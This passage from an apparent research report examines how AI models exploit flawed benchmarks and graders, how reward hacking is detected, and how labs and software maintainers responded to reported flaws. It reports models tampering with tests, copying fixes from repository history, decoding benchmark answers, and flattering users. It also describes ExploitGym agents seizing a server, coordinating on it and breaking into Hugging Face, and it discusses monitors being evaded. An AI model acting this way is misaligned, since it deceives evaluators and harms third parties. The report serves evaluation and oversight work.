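With 500 logs and reviewers who catch 60% of cases, u could be as high as 1%. At that rate, if the laboratory then trained the same model on 100,000 attempts, it might use the exploit 1,000 times. If models cheat in 0.3% of runs, someone who reads only 50 random logs has a 14% chance of seeing at least one case.

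The share of cases that reviewers catch is uncertain. METR checked one set of runs in two ways, by looking for suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. The score check found three real cases and the model found four, including two that the score check also found. The score check therefore caught half of the model's cases. If it caught half of all cases, there were about six in total, one more than the two methods found together. The real number may be higher, because both methods are likely to miss the same subtle cases.

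Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues' judge, however, missed cheating in runs of more than 100 messages, so they added a search for suspicious commands and a human review. Neither addition would help detect the wrong programs in Zhang's study, which look like honest attempts.

Asking a model whether it cheated is also unreliable. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often had not mentioned it in their written reasoning either. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the step where it cheated.

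Training against a detector can make its results less informative. If a laboratory penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to evade the monitor rather than to stop cheating. METR warned of this in 2025 and recommended repairing the grader whenever the monitor found an exploit. A year later, METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice, and wrote that a much cleaner record in a future model could be more worrying. Astra's 0.8% may well reflect better training, but Gray Swan's checks could also have missed subtler cheating.

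Even a perfect search of old logs would cover only exploits that past models were able to find. Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often. Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear trend, and the studies that Rogero reviews have conflicting results. But a model uses a flaw only if it is both able to find it and willing to use it, and ability is growing quickly. EleutherAI measured the two separately in its fine-tuned models. When asked to look for new types of exploit, GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 both found about 35%. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used them in about a quarter of cases and Qwen 3 in fewer than 5%. Logs of Qwen 3's unprompted runs would therefore have revealed little about which flaws it could find.

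Failed attempts can give earlier warning. In CAISI's SWE-bench logs, several models edited the tests that would decide their score, but this had no effect because the harness restores those files before grading. In other runs, o3 tried and failed to make the tests use a newer, already repaired copy of the project. Agents can attempt this by adding a file called sitecustomize.py, which Python loads automatically, much as pytest loads conftest.py. A review that counted only successes would have recorded no tampering with the tests, even though these models were already trying methods close to the pytest hook. A model with the same tendency and better knowledge of pytest might succeed.

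Models sometimes carry out exploits that had seemed far-fetched. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the encrypted answers online and tried to decode them, which nobody had seen a model do before. Rogero reports that it succeeded twice and failed sixteen times.

Laboratories have similarly misjudged their own models. After security incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect such severe misalignment. It then added tests, including a misconfigured security challenge with no legitimate solution.

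A maintainer can use the same idea to estimate how often models would use a described exploit. The maintainer leaves the flaw in a private copy of the benchmark, makes some tasks impossible to solve honestly, and counts the passes on those tasks. Every such pass must involve cheating, so nobody has to identify it from a log. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks built this way, models had cheating rates above 85% with loose instructions and as low as 1% with strict ones, according to Kouremetis and colleagues. The result will overstate cheating on ordinary tasks, where a model may have an honest way to pass. It also applies only to the models tested, so the maintainer has to repeat the test when a stronger model comes out.

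## What laboratories and maintainers did when a flaw was described

When someone reports a flaw, laboratories and maintainers respond with whatever information, staff and authority they have at the time, and rarely calculate expected losses. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough public information to compare what people knew with what they did. The evidence in these cases ranged from a tester's vague unease to records of agents breaking into a server.

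### KernelBench and Sakana's hundredfold speedups

In KernelBench, a model writes faster versions of kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. The grader runs a reference program and the model's program on the same input, compares the outputs and times both. On 14 February 2025, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* described one result that was far too fast. METR believed that the memory allocated for the model's output was the block the reference program had just used, which still held the correct answer, so a program could pass without computing anything.

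METR's evidence was a single suspicious result and a manual reading of the code. METR discarded that result. It also dropped 45 of the 250 tasks in the first three difficulty levels for other weaknesses, such as outputs that hardly changed with the input, which would let a program return a stored answer. These steps protected METR's measurements but did not help other users of the original benchmark.

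Six days later Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels. A reader who posts as main_horse tested the kernels and noticed a problem. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company retreated from the claimed speedups within days, and reproduces a statement in which Sakana admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", probably the one METR had described, and other exploits in the tasks. The company apologised, hardened its harness and promised a revised paper. According to a Nikkei Asia report summarised by Techmeme, its chief executive, David Ha, now expected a gain of 10% to 100%, at most a doubling of speed.

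Sakana had presumably finished its experiments before METR's post appeared, so the post could hardly have prevented the mistake. A check against the limits of the hardware might have. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's maintainers, gives an example. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes about 2 × 4096³ ≈ 137 billion operations. An H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion such operations per second, so the job needs at least

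137 × 10⁹ / (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.00014 seconds.

Any faster result must be wrong, and nobody has to know which exploit produced it. The check misses cheats that stay above the limit.

In July 2025, after the scandal, Zhu and colleagues pointed out that KernelBench still ran the reference program first, so an agent could extract its result. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained on 180 KernelBench tasks, reports that reward hacking was common there too. The model sometimes copied the reference program instead of writing a kernel, and the researchers had to add strict checks. When the maintainers released version 0.1 later that year, they listed memory reuse among the common hacks and warned that new hacks kept appearing after each patch.

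Sakana published a follow-up in September. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times when the exploitable tasks were excluded. Some kernels that exploited flaws in the benchmark had appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster than the reference. Turing, a company that sells AI training data, reports that Meta's stricter version of the benchmark cut the best model's speedup from 1.43 times to 0.88, which is slower than the baseline. Meta had also made the baseline faster, so cheating does not explain the whole drop.

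### SWE-bench's quick patch and slow withdrawal

In September 2025 a researcher at Meta reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents could look up the official fixes, because the version history in each container still included changes made after the bug was reported. The researcher included transcripts of agents searching that history, so the flaw was reported with the highest level of evidence, observed exploitation.

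The maintainers patched the containers quickly. They had already written code to hide later changes and believed it worked. They thought the flaw had gone unnoticed partly because only recent models seemed to use it. They also began making transcripts easier for outsiders to read.

A patch does not reach copies that people have already downloaded. According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the model's developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified after testing it in outdated containers. They repeated the evaluation in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%. In the first run, the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the repository history, and counting those as failures would have lowered its score to about 61%. It could evidently solve most of those tasks without copying, but only a rerun could establish that.

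Cursor later built a stricter harness, which deletes the version history before the agent starts and restores it for scoring. It also blocks network access except to an approved list of sites that supply software packages. These restrictions make the evaluation less realistic, because programmers consult history and search the web. Cursor therefore applies them only to evaluations built from public projects.

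The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified involved different flaws and took much longer. OpenAI had created it in August 2024 to repair the original benchmark. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 were kept. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that were not specified in the task. One imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that gave the function another name would fail. Other tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the bug report.

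These flaws lowered scores, but OpenAI also found contamination, which raised them. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible without inside knowledge, and its reasoning on one of them referred to the release notes of a later version of Django. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some tasks.

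On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the benchmark. It had demonstrated both problems but had not estimated how many points either added to or took from a model's score. Epoch AI had described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, which is compatible with OpenAI's count. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the 500, and OpenAI had searched where flaws were most likely. But a model that scores 80% fails only 100 tasks, so 82 flawed tasks can obscure most of the remaining differences between leading models. The same error rate would have mattered much less when the best models scored 30%.

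Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page but still publishes scores, so readers can compare new models with old ones.

### FrontierMath and a concern without shown misuse

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024 and keeps most of them secret so that models cannot train on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI wrote on the forum LessWrong that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

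A company that holds the answers could train on them, or adjust its system until it did well on those problems. Nobody produced evidence that OpenAI had done either, so the concern rested on its access and incentive. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said he believed the score was legitimate, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

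Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open about the arrangement. It also prepared a held-out set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3, which solved only about 10%. Some readers thought this confirmed their suspicions, but the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

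Held-out problems allow a fairer test, because the same model attempts both groups under the same conditions. The test is not very sensitive, though. Suppose a model's true success rate is 25% on both 250 problems with known solutions and 50 held-out ones. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.067.

Chance could plausibly explain any gap smaller than about 13 points. Fifty problems could therefore be enough to detect a model that had memorised most of the answers, but might miss one that had gained five points. The response still suited the evidence, because Epoch AI gave up some problems, accused nobody, and made later scores easier to check.

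### GPT-4o and the testers who thought it felt off

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not describe a mechanism, so their warning only just counted as a bare claim on the five-level scale. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

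OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like the new model in A/B tests, which compare results from groups given different versions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. Over the weekend, people posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas and endorsing users' delusions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, and finished about a day later.

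OpenAI said that several changes had combined badly, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward had helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings act as a grader, and flattery can raise the score without improving the answer. The A/B tests had much the same weakness because they also measured whether users liked the responses, so their favourable results were poor evidence against the testers' doubts.

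OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality. Indirect measurements or testers' impressions could be grounds for blocking it, even if A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and let some users try new versions early and comment on them.

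This is a lower standard of evidence than any maintainer in the other four cases adopted. It could stop far too many launches, because a few testers will dislike almost any new model. But a tester's impression can justify a short delay without justifying a cancellation. Asking the model to comment on a few hundred bad business plans would have taken a day or two, which is a short delay given that ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users.

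### ExploitGym and the run that continued

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a benchmark of 898 tasks built from real software vulnerabilities. An agent receives a known bug in a program and must turn it into an attack that retrieves a secret string. A judging agent then reads the record of the run to check that the attack used the intended bug.

The paper lists as a limitation that there may be tasks "where success is impossible" because the bug cannot be exploited. The researchers did not have a reference solution for every task. Their runs solved 239 tasks in total, and each of the other 659 could have been very hard or impossible. They also saw agents decide that the intended bug was useless and look for another way in. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret string on 210 tasks but used the intended bug on only 120 of them. Two of the paper's co-authors worked at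 OpenAI, so the company had access to this information. The paper did not predict that agents would attack systems outside the test.

OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran in isolated environments but shared an internal server that supplied software packages. In its technical report on what followed, OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | OpenAI's response at the time |
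|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a first unexpected file to the package server | None reported |
| 8 May | In training, tried and failed to reach the internet through the server, on a task that needed blocked web pages | None reported |
| 12 May | Left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file | None reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | A team noticed notes and forbidden internet access around this time |
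| 26 June | Gained administrator rights on the server during an ExploitGym run | None that day |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network, which set off an alert | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the break-in, rebuilt the server and blocked the known routes |
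| 8 July | Reached the internet again, a day after cyber tests resumed | None reported |
| 10–13 July | Found exposed passwords online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets | None until a new alert on 19 July |

On 19 July OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs, and the next day it connected them to the break-in that Hugging Face had already made public.

By 27 June the flaw no longer needed a demonstration, because responders knew that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. OpenAI has not said why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. It says that even after the server failed in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. The repair on 6 July closed the routes that the agents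 had used, but they found another. Many of the benchmark patches that BenchJack had defeated failed in the same way.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the events of 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret strings without attacking their targets, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judging model to disqualify them for this. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the grader worked.

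OpenAI had never switched that check on, so the agents could have submitted their strings and passed. They had assumed it was on, the same mistake a critic makes by reading a grader's description instead of its code, and this led them to attack another company.

OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may just be very hard, but the number of impossible tasks may also be higher than 198. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports that, according to the benchmark's developers, 60–70% of tasks were solvable with the usual security defences switched off, which leaves roughly 270 to 360 that were not. An agent could pass some of those in OpenAI's version by using a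 different bug, because nothing checked which bug it had used.

Impossible tasks were one cause among several. OpenAI had trained the main model to be unusually persistent, and the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. Messages from other agents led more to join. During training, the model had been rewarded for answers it got by tampering with its environment, and it did this more often as training went on. Weak isolation between the agents and the server made all of this possible. In later tests on the same tasks, the more restrictive instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

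OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. A monitor now reads agents' reasoning and actions and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If the alert is severe, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, this rule would have shifted the burden of proof from anyone who wanted to stop the run to anyone who wanted to continue it. OpenAI says the monitor would have caught the agents more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face, but it reached that conclusion already knowing what to look for.

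The notes and forbidden internet access that a team noticed around 26 May were already a reason to investigate. It is harder to say what the paper's warning alone justified. Removing every task that no model had solved would have dropped 659 tasks, including about 300 to 390 that were probably solvable, which are the ones on which later models can show progress. Less drastically, OpenAI could have limited how long agents worked on a task, let them report that a task seemed impossible, or more closely watched the runs that went on longest without a solution.

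### Alarms that were wrong or harmless

People remember these cases mostly because something went wrong. A warning that turns out to be mistaken rarely gets a technical report, so a collection of well-known cases makes warnings look more reliable than they are. If 20 of every 100 warnings are correct, and half of the correct ones become well known but only 2% of the mistaken ones do, people will remember 10 correct warnings and about 1.6 mistaken ones. About 86% of the warnings they remember will then be correct, compared with 20% of all warnings.

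Audits that count every suspicion give a better idea of how often suspicions are wrong. OpenAI chose 138 SWE-bench tasks to examine because a strong model kept failing them, which is a reasonable ground for suspicion. Its engineers found no serious flaw in 56 of them, or about 41%. The engineers could have missed some flaws, so the true rate of false alarms may be lower.

Some of METR's objections to KernelBench were also debatable. The maintainers at Scaling Intelligence Lab kept a number of the tasks that METR had removed, because the operations METR objected to are common in real programs or test useful edge cases. They repaired most of the others and replaced only those they could not fix. METR had written that many of the tasks could probably be repaired. Filtering them out was an easy way to get a clean measurement in a project that took about four engineer-weeks, but permanently deleting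 18% of the tasks would have been a poor way to maintain the benchmark.

The concern about FrontierMath may also have been a false alarm, since no one has shown that OpenAI misused the problems. But the complaint about disclosure was correct, and the held-out problems remain useful even if OpenAI did nothing wrong.

None of the five cases includes a fix that was clearly not worth making, but nobody kept the records needed to identify one. The original cleaning of SWE-bench took about 5,100 reviews and still left at least 82 flawed tasks in the benchmark. It may have been worth the effort, since the benchmark remained the standard measure for a year and a half. The new tests in Rajan's audit that rejected official fixes would have done more harm, but running them exposed the problem before anyone adopted them.

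The false alarms also matter when judging the decision of 27 June. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff received that spring or how many were harmless. If nearly all were, an experienced responder might reasonably have expected this one to be harmless too. That would excuse the estimate of p more than the decision, because an evaluation can restart after a pause, but agents with administrator rights and a route to the internet can do irreversible damage.

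### How long each response took

Laboratories and maintainers took from a few days to more than two months to respond after a flaw was described, and the delay did not depend much on the strength of the evidence.

| Case | First description | Strongest evidence before action | Main action | Time from description to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | 14 February 2025 | A reader's tests of Sakana's kernels | Sakana repaired its harness | Within about ten days |
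| SWE-bench history | September 2025 | Transcripts of agents using the flaw | Maintainers patched the containers | Days |
| FrontierMath | January 2025 | Access to the answers, with no shown misuse | Epoch AI promised held-out problems | Days |
| GPT-4o | Before 25 April 2025 | Users' examples after launch | OpenAI restored the old version | Three days after launch |
| ExploitGym | May 2026 | A traced attack on internal systems, 27 June | OpenAI stopped the runs on 19 July | About two months, and 22 days after the trace |

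Epoch AI acted on an argument within days. OpenAI paused its cyber tests briefly in early July but was still running ExploitGym three weeks after tracing the scan of its network to the benchmark. One difference was how easy the first step was. Setting aside 50 problems is easy, and so is restoring an old model that is still available. Stopping one evaluation run should have been easy too, but OpenAI had no clear rule about who could decide to do it. It has since started building tools to halt evaluations across the company and is defining who has the authority to use them.

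Sakana's release of the raw kernels shortened the delay in the KernelBench case, because an outsider could run them without permission and get an answer almost immediately. In the SWE-bench case, the reporter had transcripts that showed the component and agents using it, so the maintainers did not have to work out what the complaint meant. The first signs at OpenAI were split between one team, which saw the notes in May, and on-call staff, who saw the scan in June, and the people who could have connected the two did not have both.

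Public attention probably helped as well. The three companies that moved fastest, Sakana, Epoch AI and OpenAI with GPT-4o, were facing criticism from users or readers at the time. The agents' message board was internal, so nobody outside OpenAI could complain about it until Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

Even a fix made quickly can take months to reach everyone who uses the evaluation. Five months after METR's post, KernelBench still ran the reference program first, and the developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 were using old SWE-bench containers months after the patch. Maintainers can shorten this delay by having the harness check its own version, block runs in containers with a known flaw, and print the version beside the score.

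## What computer security requires before it pays, fixes or warns

Software companies have spent decades handling reports of attacks that nobody has carried out. Bug bounties, through which companies pay people who find vulnerabilities in their products, mostly require a working exploit. That requirement applies only to payment, and the same companies repair many bugs that nobody knows how to exploit. Governments sometimes warn the public about a weakness while keeping the evidence secret.

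### What a reporter must show to be paid

Many companies run their bug bounties through the platform HackerOne. Its *Standard Ineligible Findings* lists the reports that these programmes close as invalid except in rare cases. They include theoretical vulnerabilities that depend on unlikely circumstances, theoretical vulnerabilities with no demonstrated real-world effect, and optional precautions that a company has not taken. Another entry concerns clickjacking, in which an attacker hides a genuine web page under a fake one so that visitors press its buttons without knowing. A clickjacking report earns no bounty if the hidden page has no button that matters, because the attacker gains nothing even though the trick works.

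GitHub tightened its rules in 2026. It now asks for a working proof of concept that shows what an attacker could achieve, and it treats a report as incomplete if the reporter writes that a flaw "could lead to" harm without showing that it does. GitHub still changes its code or documentation in response to some weaker reports, but it now gives those reporters merchandise instead of money.

GitHub applies the same distinction to its AI products. Under its *Ineligible submissions*, a researcher who shows only that hidden text can influence Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, earns nothing. The researcher must also show a concrete result, such as data leaking from someone else's repository.

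Ethereum, the cryptocurrency network, asks for a fully functional proof of concept and also charges for submission. Before sending a report, the reporter must destroy some cryptocurrency and cannot get it back. Suppose a report has a chance q of being valid, the bounty is B and the fee is f. Submitting it is worthwhile only if

qB > f.

Suppose the bounty is $2,000 and the fee for submitting a report is $20. Submitting is profitable only if q, the chance that the report is valid, is above 1%. A careful researcher whose reports are right half the time expects $1,000 from each, so the fee matters little. Someone who sends 500 machine-written reports, each with a 0.2% chance of being valid, pays $10,000 in fees and expects to earn $2,000 in bounties. A fee discourages careless reports without requiring more evidence, but it works only where there is a bounty, because a volunteer who notices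 a flaw in a benchmark that offers none has no reason to pay to report it.

OpenAI (2026) set different standards for different problems when it launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March. Prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker's text hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private data, must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. For harmful agent actions outside the listed categories, a report must indicate "plausible and material harm". The agent has to perform the action, but the reporter can argue that harm is plausible without causing it. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its content rules, although OpenAI runs private bounties for some of them.

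An agent may behave differently on every run, so checking whether an attack meets a 50% rule takes many attempts. In ten attempts, an attack that works 60% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least five times, and one that works only 30% of the time has a 15% chance.

The 50% threshold also makes more sense for payment than for repair. An injection that works one time in ten would be a serious problem in a product with millions of users. In training, a model can learn an exploit that it initially uses in fewer than 1% of attempts, so a laboratory that waited for 50% reproducibility would repair its graders too late.

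### The flood of machine-written reports

These rules exist partly to cope with the number of reports. GitHub reports a sharp rise in submissions that lack a proof of concept or describe attacks that don't hold up. The most detailed public figures come from curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet that has billions of installations.

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, describes a security team of seven maintainers who received three or four reports a week and spent between a few hours and several days assessing each one. Many reports in this period were made up. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg debunked one that described a nonexistent function, a fake debugging session and a crash that never happened.

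According to LWN, a news site about Linux, Stenberg first required reporters to state on the submission form whether they had used AI, but after a few honest answers, reporters began hiding their AI use. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. He also tried shaming them publicly, which helped a little. Curl eventually stopped paying bounties.

| Period | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | What curl did |
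|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Less than half the 2025 rate | About 15% | Paid bounties |
| 2025 | Three or four a week in September | Fell below 5% | Ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 |
| Spring 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | Took reports without paying |
| October 2026 | About ten a day at the peak | Not published | Moved minor reports into the open |

The Russian site LINUX.ORG.RU (2026) reports the fall to below 5%, and *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, reports the recovery. To find one vulnerability, the maintainers had to assess 20 reports at 5% and about seven at 15%.

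The junk went away after the bounty ended, but better AI tools are probably a large part of the explanation. Models improved during those months, and maintainers of about 30 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same change.

The good reports proved harder to handle than the bad ones, because maintainers cannot dismiss them quickly. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest. In his weekly letter of 24 October, Stenberg described about ten new reports a day. At only two hours each, assessment alone would take each member of a team of seven nearly three hours a day.

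A proof of concept still shows that a bug is real, but requiring one no longer keeps down the number of reports. Writing one used to be a difficult part of a researcher's work, which discouraged people who were not prepared to spend several days on it. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that it is now "just a prompt or two".

Even as evidence, a proof of concept can establish less than the reporter claims. In November 2026 OSS-Scanner, a free Anthropic service that searches open-source software for vulnerabilities, sent curl 45 reports along with code to reproduce the findings. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' first verdicts:

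- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity
- 36 were ordinary bugs
- 3 were not bugs
- 1 was completely wrong, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real fault, but only 5 identified a danger to anyone. Many of the faults appeared only when a program used curl in a way that no real program would. The reproduction code showed that curl misbehaved, but the maintainers still had to judge whether the fault mattered. Someone who receives a working exploit for a benchmark has to make a similar judgement.

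To share the work, the curl project has since 26 October required researchers to post low- and medium-severity reports publicly, so anyone can help assess them or check a patch (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Only serious reports stay private until a fix is ready, and more than 90% of past submissions fell below that level. Attackers can also read the public reports and have slightly more time to exploit each flaw, but Stenberg accepts this because these flaws do little damage.

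### Repairing what nobody has exploited

curl treats payment and repair separately. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* offers no rewards but includes the sentence "We fix all known bugs." The 36 ordinary bugs from OSS-Scanner therefore needed fixes even though they did not qualify as security issues. The policy is demanding, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed two weeks after the reports arrived.

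SHA-1 is a well-known case in which people acted on an argument for a flaw long before anyone could demonstrate the flaw. SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, in this case 160 bits. Digital signatures sign the fingerprint instead of the file. Two files with the same fingerprint are called a collision. If an attacker can create a collision between a harmless file and a harmful one, a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the harmful one. Finding a collision by trying files at random should take about 2⁸⁰ computations.

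In 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack that could find two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash in fewer than 2⁶⁹ hash operations, at least 2,048 times less work than the roughly 2⁸⁰ needed by brute force. This was still more computation than they could run. The security expert Bruce Schneier estimated that a machine able to do it in 56 hours would cost $25 million to $38 million. But Wang's team had produced a real collision in a weakened SHA-1 with 58 steps instead of 80, so their argument came with a partial demonstration, and other cryptographers could check the remaining mathematics.

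NIST had already intended to retire SHA-1 by 2010. In 2006 it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical, and to sign only with its successors after 2010. It later gave agencies until the end of 2013 to stop creating SHA-1 signatures. In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published the first collision in the full function, two different PDF files with the same fingerprint. They needed about 2⁶³ computations, 64 times fewer than the 2005 figure, because cryptographers had kept improving the attack.

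An agency that insisted on a demonstration would have waited 12 years and then had to replace SHA-1 in a hurry. NIST could move early partly because a replacement, SHA-2, had been available since 2002. If the attack had turned out to be impractical, the agencies would have lost some time and money but ended up with a stronger hash function. Chrome and Firefox, by contrast, kept trusting SHA-1 certificates from public websites until early 2017, and the developers of Git, which programmers use to track changes to code, wrote their plan for replacing SHA-1 after the collision appeared.

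People can also be wrong about what an attacker could do with a small flaw. In July 2014 Tavis Ormandy, a researcher at Google, reported a bug in glibc, the library of basic functions that most Linux programs use. Under certain conditions, glibc wrote a single zero byte past the end of a block of memory. Some developers doubted that anyone could use this to take over a computer. In August, Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, published an exploit that used that byte to give an ordinary user full control of a Linux system.

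The glibc maintainers then disabled the faulty feature within days. It had not worked properly for more than a decade, so users lost nothing. The maintainers could have done this in July without settling whether the byte was exploitable, which took skilled people weeks to show. The decision rule described earlier also supports fixing first, because testing first never saves effort when the fix takes less effort than the test.

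### The Linux kernel's numbers

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, require less proof than most developers before they flag a vulnerability. Since February 2024 they have assigned their own CVE numbers, the public identifiers that companies use to track vulnerabilities. They give a number to nearly any bug fix that might affect security, even if nobody has shown that the bug is exploitable. They reason that almost any kernel bug could compromise a system, and that the people who fix a bug often cannot tell how an attacker might use it. They normally assign the number only once a fix is available.

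This produced more than 3,000 CVE numbers in 2024, and many users complained. Contracts or regulations require some companies to deal with every CVE within a fixed time, so they have to do work even when a bug affects hardware they don't own. Security staff also objected that the dangerous bugs were now hard to pick out. The kernel developers advise installing every stable update instead of selecting individual fixes, since they test the updates as a whole.

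That advice suits a company that can update its machines easily, but not one that has to retest a medical device after every change. The kernel developers have avoided having to prove that bugs are exploitable by leaving their users to judge which ones matter. Benchmark maintainers would leave their users with the same task if they published every suspected flaw in a grader without estimating its effect on scores.

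### How CVSS grades an exploit

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. Version 4, which the industry group FIRST published in 2023, has a separate measure for the state of the evidence, called Exploit Maturity. It has three grades:

- Attacked: someone has reported attacks or attempted attacks, or there are tools that make an attack easy.
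- Proof-of-Concept: exploit code is public, but the assessor knows of no attacks and no such tools.
- Unreported: the assessor knows of neither public exploit code nor attacks.

If nobody fills in the grade, the formula scores the vulnerability as if attacks were happening, so an organisation has to look for evidence before it can lower the score.

How far a flaw's score falls when there is no known attack depends heavily on how severe the flaw is. A vulnerability that gives anyone on the internet full control of a system, with no login, scores 9.3 if attackers are using it, 8.9 if there is only a proof of concept, and 8.1 if nothing has been reported. A flaw that requires an ordinary login and does limited damage falls much further, from 5.3 to 2.1, if there is only a proof of concept. The absence of a known attack is therefore a reason to postpone small repairs, but hardly ever urgent ones.

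CVSS does not grade the quality of an argument, so a vague suspicion and a careful derivation from the source code are both rated Unreported. The distinction matters less in software, where a researcher can usually build an exploit to settle the question, than for a laboratory's private training grader, where the people who understand a flaw may have no way to run anything. The curl project rejects CVSS because its maintainers think the scores often miss what matters, and they already find it hard to choose between four severity levels.

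### Two attacks with different kinds of proof

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms, both found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. Only one of the attacks can be run, so outsiders had to check them in different ways.

The first attack is on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure. For HAWK-256, a small version, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions are still impractical. Anthropic released code for the attack, so doubters can run it and see whether it recovers the secret key, even if they don't follow the mathematics.

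The second is on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's data. The version Anthropic studied scrambles its input in 10 rounds, but the attack works only on a weakened form with 7. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack of its type, but the attacker would first need the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take more than a trillion years to obtain at a trillion messages a second.

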